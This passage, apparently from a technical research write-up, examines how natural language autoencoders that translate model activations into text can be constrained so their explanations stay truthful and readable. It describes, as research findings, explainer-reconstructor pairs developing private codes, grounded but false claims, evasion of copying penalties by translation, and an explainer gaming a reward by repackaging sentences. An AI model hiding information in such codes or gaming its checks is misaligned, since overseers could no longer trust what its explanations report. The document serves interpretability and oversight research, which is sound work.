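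On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 percentage points, but the more powerful probe's was only 4.5, so it learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did little for selectivity, while some other limits on the probe increased it.

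In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued instead that researchers estimating how much information a representation contains should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a less accurate one underestimates the amount. *Pareto Probing*, a later paper by Pimentel and others, proposed reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, so researchers don't have to choose a single probe.

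The two positions concern different questions, and both matter for an NLA. A strong reader is better for finding out whether an explanation contains some fact about the activation, because a weak one may miss it. But the reconstructor also determines what the explainer learns to write, and the explainer isn't rewarded for stating conclusions that a strong reconstructor can reach without being told. So it makes sense to train with a limited reconstructor and report results for readers of several sizes.

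Hewitt and Liang's random labels could also be adapted to reconstructors. A builder could pair each topic heading in the explanations with a random vector and test how easily reconstructors of different sizes learn the pairs. A reconstructor that learns them quickly would also learn a private code easily.

### Choosing a size

A builder can compare reconstructor sizes before any reinforcement learning. The numbers in the following example are invented. The activations come from layer 24 of a target model, and the candidate reconstructors are copies of that model with 2, 6, 12 or 24 layers. Each has access to the whole input.

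At each size, the builder trains three reconstructors on the same activations for the same length of time. The first gets only the input, which gives the baseline F0. The second gets the input and an explanation from an existing NLA, which gives F1. The third gets the input and a summary of the kind used in the warm start, which a language model wrote from the input alone. The builder scores all three on documents held out from training.

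The summary shows how much a reconstructor gains from information that a person could see in the text. The gain is again the share of the baseline's error that the added text removes. If the summary helps as much as an explanation of the activation does, the explanation's gain is poor evidence that it tells a person anything the text doesn't.

| Layers | F0 | With summary | With explanation (F1) | Gain from summary | Gain from explanation |
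|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the reconstructor has two layers, the summary helps almost as much as the explanation, so training against this reconstructor would mostly teach the explainer to describe the text. A 24-layer reconstructor does nearly as well without help. If F1 varies by 0.005 between repeated training runs, the gain changes by 0.17, which is more than the gain itself.

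Twelve layers is the best choice here. A summary adds very little because this reconstructor already extracts most of the same information from the input, but the explanation still removes about a quarter of the remaining error. The same shift of 0.005 in F1 would change that fraction by only 0.02. Six layers would give a larger absolute improvement, 0.12 instead of 0.07, but more of it would come from information a person could get by reading the text.

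An explanation could also beat a summary by mentioning some of the many visible details that the summary leaves out. A more direct check uses problems with known intermediate results. The builder can take inputs such as "4 * 7 =", confirm with a probe that the activation holds 28, and add "28" to the text that the reconstructor receives. If the reconstruction error doesn't fall, the reconstructor is either strong enough to do the multiplication itself or too weak to use the answer. Its error on the input alone helps to distinguish these two cases.

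These runs use explanations from an NLA whose reconstructor never saw the input. Those explanations probably contain a lot of guessed text, and the runs probably understate what a better explainer could add. The best size may change once the new pair has trained together for a while, so the builder should then repeat the comparison with the new pair's explanations.

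## Limiting the length and form of the explanation

A builder can also leave the reconstructor unchanged and restrict the explanation it receives. An explanation with room for only a few facts should contain the ones that help reconstruction most, but those facts may already be clear from the input.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues gave this approach a formal basis in 1999 with the information bottleneck. A source s, such as a photograph, passes through a message z, and a reader uses the message to predict a target y, such as what the photograph shows. The best message maximises

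I(z; y) − β I(z; s)

The first term is the information the message gives about the target. The second is the information it keeps about the source, and β sets the penalty for keeping it. When the penalty is high, the message leaves out whatever doesn't help predict the target.

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) adapted the objective to neural networks and tested it on images of handwritten digits. A network with the bottleneck misclassified 1.13 per cent of the digits, compared with 1.38 per cent for an ordinary one. The best results came when the message kept roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. The error rate rose sharply below log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because the message could no longer distinguish all ten digits.

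Much of the information in an image has nothing to do with which digit it shows, so the bottleneck can discard that information. In an NLA, however, the activation h is both source and target, so the objective collapses to (1 − β) I(z; h). The best message conveys as much as possible about h if β is below 1 and nothing if β is above 1, and no value of β favours one kind of content over another.

Charging for information about the input x instead of the activation doesn't help, because the two amounts are equal:

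I(z; x) = I(z; h)

The explainer receives only h, so it can't reveal anything about x that h doesn't contain. Because h is a fixed function of x, whatever the message reveals about h also narrows down x. After "4 * 7 =", the explanation "28" counts as information about the input just as "4" does. The bottleneck can therefore limit how much an explanation conveys, but it can't separate what was concluded from the input from what was copied from it.

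Neither term is easy to compute for a large network, so Alemi and colleagues replace both with bounds. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, their version for an NLA would minimise

E ‖h − R(z)‖² + β E KL( p(z | h) ‖ r(z) )

Here p(z | h) is the explainer's distribution over texts and r(z) is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the activation. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a variational autoencoder is roughly the special case in which source and target are the same, β is 1 and r is fixed.

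This is the usual NLA loss with a KL penalty, so the penalty can also limit the information in the explanations. If the reference model never sees the activation, the average KL divergence is an upper limit on that information. Chalnev's penalty in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* sets this limit because its reference is the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which reads only the generated text. If the reference is an earlier version of the explainer that does receive the activation, the KL divergence measures how far the explainer has drifted from that version and sets no such limit.

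### An earlier explainer trained to be brief

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses the same objective to explain a classifier's decisions. In its system, VIBI, an explainer picks a fixed number of words from a text, and a second network predicts the classifier's decision from those words alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes retained information about the text.

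VIBI was tested on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. People saw five words from each review, chosen by VIBI or by one of three other methods, and guessed whether the network's label was positive, negative or neutral. Their guesses matched the label 44.7 per cent of the time with VIBI's words and 34 to 36 per cent of the time with the other methods' words.

During training, the second network still received the unselected words at low strength. It agreed with the classifier on 74.4 per cent of reviews under those conditions, but on only 65.7 per cent once Bang and colleagues removed the unselected words completely, so some of the information had bypassed the explanation. An NLA doesn't have this particular problem, because its reconstructor receives only whole tokens.

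VIBI's explanations are short and consist entirely of words copied from the input. They are still useful, because someone reading a review doesn't know which words the classifier relied on. Readers learn less from a quotation in an NLA explanation, because the last few words of the input affect almost any activation.

### How much a text can carry

A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17.2 bits. An explanation of 500 tokens can therefore carry at most about 8,600 bits, and Chalnev's 128 tokens can carry at most about 2,200.

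Fluent text carries far less information because much of it is predictable. Suppose, for illustration, that a good language model's uncertainty about the next token averages 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Then 500 tokens carry 1,500 bits and 128 tokens carry 384. A builder can measure the real figure by averaging −log₂ of the probability that a reference model gives each token of the explanations.

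Some of those bits carry no information about the activation, because the explainer samples its words at random. If this randomness accounts for 2 of the 3 bits per token, only 1 bit per token is left to describe the activation, or 500 bits in all.

Even so, this is plenty for some tests. Picking out one activation among 1,000, as Chalnev's descriptions usually did, takes only about 10 bits, which a single token could in principle carry.

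### Whether 500 tokens rule out repeating the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that explanations under 500 tokens can't reproduce longer inputs. This is plainly true of word-for-word copying, but as a claim about information it depends on the explanations staying fluent. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token input contains 3,000 bits, which would fit into 500 arbitrary tokens. Such text would look like gibberish, and the KL penalty discourages it. In fluent prose, 500 tokens would hold only 1,500 bits, half of the information in that input.

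The argument also depends on long contexts. Bazzani and Mossing used contexts of at most 300 tokens, and a 500-token explanation could contain one in full.

More importantly, the last 12 tokens, from which a reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64, take up only 2.4 per cent of a 500-token explanation and 9.4 per cent of a 128-token one. A 20-token limit would still leave room for them, but only 8 tokens for everything else.

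The same figures fit the suggestion by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than further quotation. The first dozen quoted tokens each add about 0.05 FVE on average. Once the explainer has quoted them, quoting older text probably adds much less per token, so a description could add as much. This would lead to explanations that quote in places and describe elsewhere, which is roughly what the team observed.

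### Charging for length

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward for each token in the explanation. This rewards the explainer for stopping early, which a hard limit does not do. Unlike the input-only score, the penalty differs between explanations of the same activation, so it changes which ones GRPO reinforces.

Shorter explanations are more practical to generate. At about 500 tokens per activation, explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explanations much longer than this impractical.

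The forum post *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* reports results from several NLAs trained for Qwen3-8B with different length penalties. With λ at 0.002, explanations became about 40 per cent shorter than with no penalty, and FVE fell by 0.015. With λ at 0.001, FVE rose by 0.007. If that rise is chance variation between runs, the fall at 0.002 is not much larger than that variation. Much of the usual length therefore adds very little to reconstruction, though these figures don't show whether the missing text was quotation, description or padding.

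Shortening an explanation after training lowers FVE more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compress finished explanations to two or three sentences, and FVE dropped substantially. That was probably a deeper cut, and their reconstructor had not trained on such short texts. To measure how much a given length lowers FVE, a builder should train at that length.

The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, a λ of 0.002 means that each token has to lower the error by about 0.2 per cent to offset its length penalty. If the reward is based on the plain error, the same λ can penalise length much more heavily.

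A length penalty removes the tokens that help reconstruction least, which may be the ones a reader most wants. In the earlier invented example, quoting the last 20 tokens scores 0.50, and stating the model's conclusion takes 10 tokens. The table shows the FVE after subtracting each of three per-token penalties.

| Explanation | Tokens | FVE | After 0.005 per token | After 0.007 per token | After 0.010 per token |
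|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 tokens and the conclusion | 30 | 0.56 | **0.41** | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Last 20 tokens | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.36** | 0.30 |
| Last 10 tokens and the conclusion | 20 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Last 10 tokens | 10 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.35 | **0.32** |
| The conclusion alone | 10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

As the penalty rises, the explanation loses its conclusion first and then the older half of its quotation. The most recent words remain longest.

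The ranking changes if the reconstructor already has those 20 tokens. An empty explanation then scores 0.50. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, quoting the text lowers the score to 0.40, while stating the conclusion raises it to 0.51. A length penalty therefore works well with a reconstructor that has the input, because repeating the input now lowers the reward rather than leaving it unchanged. But stating the conclusion beats an empty explanation by only 0.01, and above 0.006 per token the empty explanation scores best. Early in training, when explanations are still poor, even a small penalty could teach the explainer to write nothing, so it would be sensible to start λ at zero and raise it later.

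Penalizing each token also encourages shorthand. "The" carries the same penalty as "Austin" but helps reconstruction much less, so the explainer scores better by dropping small words. "The model considered Houston but settled on Austin" might shrink to "Houston, Austin", which no longer shows which answer the model chose. Writing quality already declined steadily during training in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. With more pressure to be brief, shorthand could turn into a private code.

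A KL penalty against a reference model that isn't given the activation is a gentler way to penalize content. Predictable words, including most grammar, add almost nothing to the penalty, so it falls mainly on surprising words. The drawback is that it penalizes rare names and exact figures more than vague wording. The reference model should not be given the input either, because it could then predict quotations easily, and quoting would add almost nothing to the penalty.

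Short explanations can also look more accurate because they claim less. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model score explanations from 1 to 9 for accuracy and told it to prefer a short, entirely correct explanation to a richer one with errors. That preference is reasonable, but an explainer could raise its score by leaving out any claim that might be wrong. The judge also checked claims about the input against the document, so a correct quotation would count as accurate.

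### Penalising copied wording

A more direct measure is to penalise copying. The explainer isn't given the input, but the training program has it and can subtract a penalty for every run of, say, five or more tokens that also appears in the input. With a threshold of five, most explanations from Bazzani and Mossing's baseline would probably incur no penalty, while most of those from their 12-position NLA would.

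An outright ban would stop the explainer from writing any token that completes such a run. This is stricter, but the explainer could then be used only when the input is available, and it couldn't repeat a book title or a line of code even when the exact words matter.

Either version catches only exact wording, so a filter for repeated phrases would miss Chalnev's example of Sarah and her marbles and the paraphrases reported in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

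An explainer could also avoid a copying penalty by quoting the input in French. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating explanations into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the explainer could keep most of its reward.

Worse, the penalty can reward errors. Changing one name in a quoted sentence breaks up the run of copied words, and the altered sentence may still help reconstruction, so a near-quotation with a wrong detail could score higher than an exact quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims from explanations increased reconstruction error more when the claims were related to the input than when they were unrelated.

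Penalising similar meaning instead of similar wording would catch paraphrases and translations. But if the conversation is about Russia, it would also penalise the explanation "the model has concluded that the user is Russian", even though a reader can't tell from the topic that the model has concluded this.

### A short list of concepts

The explanation can be a list of concepts from a fixed dictionary instead of prose, as in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The encoder, a single linear layer, scores an activation from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. The decoder, a lightly modified copy of the same model, receives only those concepts and their strengths.

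They trained both parts on web text cut into consecutive stretches of 16 tokens. The target model processes the first two stretches, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model believes. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't fit the list to the answer.

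Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 gives about 196 bits per activation, no more than 11 or 12 free tokens could carry. The concepts' strengths, stored at 16 bits each, could hold another 256 bits. A person reading the concept names doesn't see these strengths, so the decoder may be using information that the names don't show.

The bottleneck reduced performance only a little on some tasks but a lot on others. After training on at least 36 million tokens, the system matched a decoder that read the full activations on questions about a user's age and gender, which were left out of the training questions. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the system could tell that a disguised request had tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions. When the disguise was a story about a dream, it recognised the danger about half the time, while every other method did so less than 30 per cent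 of the time. With a more complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the system's success rate.

Training for prediction doesn't stop the encoder from repeating the text. The decoder doesn't see the stretch of text that the activations come from, so concepts that identify recent words help it predict what follows. Many concepts correspond to particular words, such as "purse" or "jeans".

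The names can also mislead. In one example, a hidden instruction implied that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The relevant concepts at the user's message included "Jeff" and "Luis", which appear nowhere in the conversation. They seem to have conveyed that the user was a man, but a reader would have to guess that.

A list of concepts also has no grammar to show who did what to whom. Huang and colleagues suggest adding relations between concepts, which would bring the list closer to sentences.

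In one case the list did reveal something that the input doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. On such questions, date-related concepts were among the most active more than 90 per cent of the time, although the questions don't mention dates. Earlier research had traced the error to date-related neurons, and suppressing those neurons corrected the model's answers. Only about 30 per cent of the decoder's own replies mentioned times and dates.

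## Regularising the pair so that words keep their ordinary meaning

The reconstruction loss doesn't require words to keep their English meanings. Suppose an NLA describes the settings of stories correctly, and someone edits both models so that the explainer swaps the words "forest" and "market" and the reconstructor reads each as the other. Every reconstruction stays the same, but every claim about forests and markets is now false.

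The same holds for any rewriting rule π that the reconstructor can undo. If the explainer writes π(*z*) instead of *z*, and the reconstructor undoes the rule before doing what it did before, the rebuilt activation is

R(π⁻¹(π(*z*))) = R(*z*)

and the loss doesn't change. English is therefore one of a vast number of languages with the same score. The pair stays in English only because training starts there and something makes it costly to leave.

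A tight length limit or a small reconstructor can encourage the pair to replace ordinary English with a code, because a code can be shorter and easy to look up. Giving the reconstructor the input creates another opportunity for a code. If the input shows that a story is set in a forest, the reconstructor doesn't need the explanation for that, so the explainer can use the name of the place to signal something else. With 12 possible places, the name could carry up to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

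Each of the usual safeguards acts on a different part of the system.

| Safeguard | What it constrains | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | The language in which training begins | Whatever the pair learns later |
| KL penalty | Drift of the explainer's wording from a reference model | False statements that the reference finds as likely as true ones |
| Frozen reconstructor | Adaptation to the explainer | Imitations of the input |
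| Periodically reset reconstructor | Codes that take long to learn | Codes that are quick to learn |
| Several reconstructors | Codes that only one reader knows | Codes that all of them learned from the same texts |
| Paraphrasing before reconstruction | Word choice, order and punctuation | False statements, which a paraphrase preserves |
| Reward for supported claims | Statements that a judge can check | Claims about the model's internal state |

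### The warm start and the KL penalty

Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. They think enough further optimisation would probably bring the problem back, although they haven't seen this in their later runs.

Which errors the KL penalty discourages depends on whether the reference model can read the activation. In the forest story, a reference that reads the activation might give "forest" a probability of 0.30 and "market" 0.01. An explainer that always writes "market" would then incur a penalty of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, at that word, compared with 1.2 for "forest". A reference that doesn't read the activation might give both words a probability of 0.02, so the penalty would be 3.9 either way, and it would discourage gibberish but not a false setting.

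Bazzani and Mossing use each run's own starting checkpoint as the reference, with a coefficient of 0.01. If that checkpoint takes the activation as input, the penalty does favour "forest", but only as far as the checkpoint is accurate. An explainer still makes many mistakes after a warm start on summaries, and the penalty preserves them by keeping the trained explainer close to that checkpoint.

### Starting from false summaries

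To find out how much of an explanation comes from the warm-start summaries, researchers changed only those summaries, which Claude wrote, and kept the rest of the training the same. Their control NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached an FVE of 0.70.

In the first test, every summary ended with a sentence declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the explainer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. A fixed sentence gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, and it used up part of a 150-token limit. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its wording, mentions fell to 9 per cent of explanations within 100 iterations and 0.6 per cent within 200. So training can remove a bias unrelated to the activation, though the length limit probably helped here.

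For the second, harder test, the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim for truth, with partial credit.

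| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the pair after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Truth of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Truth of claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An NLA whose claims were almost all false rebuilt activations nearly as well as the control. Training made its claims slightly more truthful but the control's claims much less truthful.

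There are two plausible explanations. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was invented, and that word may account for most of the score. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, and the resulting NLA reached 0.67 after 540 iterations. Alternatively, the false statements may have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor learned to use, which would make them something close to a private code. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

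It also used one fairly small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's team had used. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. About 64 per cent of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Its rate of false claims also didn't rise during training. A different model judged those claims, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the decline in truthfulness may not occur in larger systems.

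### Tests that keep the meaning and change the words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting finished explanations and measuring how much FVE fell. If FVE depended on exact phrasing or on the order of the points, a rewrite with the same meaning should lower it sharply. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French each lowered it only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training.

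Compressing the explanation and removing claims that contradicted each other both did much more damage. The team doesn't count either result as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the reconstructor may have been getting something useful from false claims, unless removing the contradictions also removed true ones.

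Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is a rescaled cosine similarity, where 0 means a reconstruction matched to the wrong activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.70 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
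| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Shuffling individual words lowered the score far more than Anthropic's shuffling of whole bullet points did, which is consistent with the reconstructor reading sentences in roughly the usual way. The score depends on the content words but holds up when synonyms replace them.

Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and checked whether the score dropped by more than 0.05. It did for only 2.1 per cent of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, since a control in the same study recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. An earlier set of edits, about a third of which changed more than the intended claim, made the share look roughly seven times as large.

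An informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B seems to suggest the opposite. A researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in explanations with others of the same kind, for example changing Bing Maps to a Stripe payment service. FVE fell by an average of 0.219. Rewriting the topics and styles while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072, yet about 90 per cent of the specific claims had no support in the input. On Anthropic's public checkpoints, the corresponding drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

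The two results are compatible if explanations repeat the same information. If an explanation hints at mapping software in four places, its score drops a little when one hint changes and a lot when all four do. Replacing every specific detail also changes the overall topic, which Dingeto thinks accounts for most of the score.

None of these rewrites can expose a false statement that the reconstructor has learned to use. If "market" stands for a forest, a paraphrase will still set the story at a market and a French translation will use *marché*, so the reconstructor can recover the forest from either. Anthropic's tests are good evidence against codes in phrasing, order or punctuation, but not against codes made of ordinary false statements.

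### Private codes where the truth is known

To look for codes of that kind, Dingeto built a setting in which a program could check every claim. Small language models learned from 120,000 stories made from a template with blanks for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the first three blanks and before the last two, so it couldn't hold the activity or the ending. The explainer and reconstructor, each with half a billion parameters, first trained on correct descriptions of whole stories. The explainer then trained in rounds on its own best-scoring explanations.

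One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The explainer placed Mia "at the market carrying a mirror", then had her paint and find a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. Changing "paint" lowered it by 0.14, although the activation was taken before the story mentioned any activity. Changing the correct name, Mia, lowered it by only 0.01.

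Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it harms the reconstruction. Grounded but false claims appeared systematically in all five standard runs, which covered this template and a second one about a marketplace. In the affected blanks, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80.

A false claim can be grounded without being a private code. When Chalnev's explainer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles instead of Alice giving away apples, almost any reader would have imagined a similar situation. To tell the two cases apart, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the explainer's texts. In the blanks with suspected codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop occurred because the new reconstructor had not learned the convention, not because it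 was worse overall. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave nearly the same result.

This is the clearest evidence that a pair can develop a private code despite a warm start in correct English. But the template made this easy, because the explainer had learned to name an activity and an ending every time, even though the activation held neither. Each explanation therefore had two slots with nothing true to put in them. An explainer writing freely can leave them out. Dingeto did not demonstrate private codes in the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, where the main finding was that single claims hardly mattered.

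### Why Dingeto changed the target model

Dingeto first tried to make the released explainer write more grounded claims by rewarding it for them, both with GRPO and by keeping only the best samples. The reward went up, but the independent test of single claims showed no improvement. The explainer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

Another attempt, in the template setting, was to train the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This removed information from the activations, and even newly trained probes could no longer recover it. The target model's predictions were as good as before, so the removal could not be detected from its ordinary loss.

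The method that worked, RECAP, also trains the target model, but against facts from outside it. Small linear classifiers read the activation and predict chosen content, such as the place in the story. The target model trains to help them:

L = L_LM + *w* L_heads

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the classifiers' loss, and *w* is the weight on L_heads. In the template setting, new NLAs trained on these target models produced explanations that gave the chosen content correctly almost every time. No code developed in any of the five runs, and prediction became only very slightly worse.

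The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. New explainers named words correctly 44 to 46 per cent of the time with RECAP and at most 6 per cent without it. The gap between grounded and true claims narrowed from 0.42 to 0.33, so false but useful wording remained common. When training continued without the classifiers, the chosen content also became harder to read within a few hundred steps.

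A more basic problem with RECAP is that the content chosen for Pythia, which common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, is already visible in the input. A builder could instead choose content that the input doesn't show, such as the product in "4 * 7 =", but would need to know the right answers in advance. RECAP also changes the target model, so it can't explain an already trained model that someone wants to leave unchanged.

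### Changing who reads the explanation

The other option is to stop the reconstructor from learning the code. Freezing it does this completely but brings back the incentive to imitate the input. When Dingeto gave the released Qwen2.5-7B reconstructor the actual input instead of an explanation, its score dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Training seems to have made it much worse at using ordinary text. Dingeto attributes part of the drop, but not most of it, to this specialisation. Specialisation still lowers the score for copying the input, and freezing the reconstructor would remove that penalty.

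A builder could instead reset the reconstructor to its warm-start weights from time to time. After a reset, the reconstructor should be able to use a plain description immediately, but it can use an arbitrary code only after seeing enough examples. It will relearn the code if it then trains on the explainer's current texts, so the reset helps most if the explainer is rewarded soon afterwards. Rewards just after a reset will be noisier, and some true but unfamiliar descriptions will score poorly along with the codes.

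Using several reconstructors works only if they learn from different texts. Suppose the explainer's regular partner knows that "market" means a forest and an independent reconstructor doesn't. With invented errors, the comparison might look like this:

| Explanation | Partner's error | Independent reader's error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "market" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "forest" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

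The average rewards "forest", whereas the partner alone would reward "market". If both reconstructors trained on this explainer's texts, both would learn the code and the independent one would add nothing. It could instead train on summaries by another language model, or on texts from an explainer with a different starting point. The headline score will probably be lower. In Dingeto's standard runs, the partner scored 0.17 to 0.38 higher than the independent reconstructor, and much of that difference presumably came from the codes.

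Paraphrasing each explanation before the reconstructor reads it constrains the message. The explainer already learns by reinforcement, so its training needs no gradient through the paraphraser. Codes in word choice or punctuation would no longer raise the reward, and ambiguous shorthand might not either. If the explainer writes "Houston, Austin", the paraphraser has to guess which city the model chose, and a wrong guess will sometimes lower the reward. Dingeto's paraphrases kept 89 per cent of the score without retraining, so paraphrasing would probably reduce the score only modestly. The paraphraser should not see the input, because it could then correct the explanation and hide the explainer's mistakes.

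### Rewarding claims that a judge can check

The most direct way to discourage false statements is to penalise them. After 500 iterations of ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more with an added reward from Claude Opus 4.8. The judge saw the input, four sampled continuations of it and a group of explanations, and gave each explanation a score *s* from 1 to 9. The added reward was

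β(*s* − 5) / 4

With β set to 0.0213, the judge's contribution to the reward ranges from −0.0213 to +0.0213. This value of β was chosen so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

The short phase substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the input. The NLAs became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but they did not otherwise get meaningfully worse.

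An earlier version penalised false claims throughout training, and its explanations became vague. For example, one text announced an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The baseline NLA falsely connected it to UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The earlier version described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is hard to fault but tells a reader very little. Even the 50-iteration phase raised judged vagueness from 3.2 to 3.6, so a builder should track vagueness alongside accuracy and stop early.

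The researcher who swapped names in the Qwen3.6-27B explanations also tried a simpler reward, the share of an explanation's names and numbers that appear in the input. If an explanation mentions Jake and 17 and only Jake is in the input, it scores 0.5. Over 800 further steps, the average share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE moved from 0.413 to 0.419. In this single run, more accurate names didn't require worse reconstruction. But the reward directly optimises this share, and an explainer can raise it by copying names from the input.

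*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the reconstructor. Its system, AVPO, trains an explainer to recover the input text from an activation. A separate, frozen language model then answers questions about the input using only the recovered text. The reward combines the quality of those answers with the overlap in names and numbers. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer on pairs of better and worse texts, making the better text more likely. Because the frozen model never adapts to the explainer, training can't give "market" a new meaning that the two share.

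With a 4-billion-parameter explainer reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average answer score rose from 0.389 to 0.624 over four rounds. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.492, though the comparison didn't include NLAs. A frozen reader protects the meaning of words but doesn't guarantee good prose. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5 to 36.6 per cent.

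Zhao and colleagues also tested summaries of clinical notes, using Llama-3.1-8B itself as the explainer. AVPO invented a patient's name in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 per cent for three methods trained to answer questions. The rate was already 6 per cent before the preference training, so that training doesn't explain the difference. AVPO mostly left names out, and got them right only 3 per cent of the time.

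All three rewards check claims against the input, so they encourage repeating it. AVPO's explicit goal is to recover the input. Bazzani and Mossing's judge is a partial exception, because half of its score concerns what comes next. If the sampled continuations come from the target model, a correct prediction can give a reader information that isn't in the input. Claims about the model's internal state don't affect the score, because the judge can't check them.

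A builder who gives the reconstructor the input can instead have the judge penalise contradictions of the input and give no reward for correct restatements. Repeating the input then earns no reward from the reconstructor or the judge, and an explanation that says "market" when the input is a story about a forest is penalised. An explanation that omits the setting avoids the penalty, which is fine because the reader can already see the setting in the input. The judge still couldn't catch a code hidden in claims about the model, for example if "the model has settled on Austin" stood for something unrelated. Catching that requires an independent reconstructor, or inputs for which the builder already knows what the model has computed.

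## Deciding how much reconstruction to ask for

Most ways of limiting an NLA lower its reconstruction score (FVE). An unrestricted pair can raise FVE with any text that helps the reconstructor, including quotations, private codes and false statements. A pair whose explanations must also work for an independent reconstructor scores lower, but more of its score comes from the explanations' plain meaning. The builder has to decide how much FVE to give up for that. The builder faces a similar choice about how long to train, because FVE keeps rising after some other qualities of the explanations have stopped improving.

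How much reconstruction to ask for depends partly on what the NLA is for. Someone who only reads explanations can tolerate a rough reconstruction, but someone who puts rebuilt activations back into the target model needs a better one. In the rhyming-couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the difference between two rebuilt activations, so errors common to both cancelled out. When they instead replaced Claude Opus 4.6's whole activation with the rebuilt one, changing the rabbit to a mouse had no effect. Possible reasons include imperfect reconstruction and the choice of layer. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

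### What FVE gives weight to

FVE weights each piece of content by the variance it accounts for. Suppose some property, such as the model's suspicion that someone is testing it, is present in a fraction p of activations and shifts each of them by a vector d. If the property is independent of everything else, its contribution to the total variance is

p(1 − p)‖d‖²

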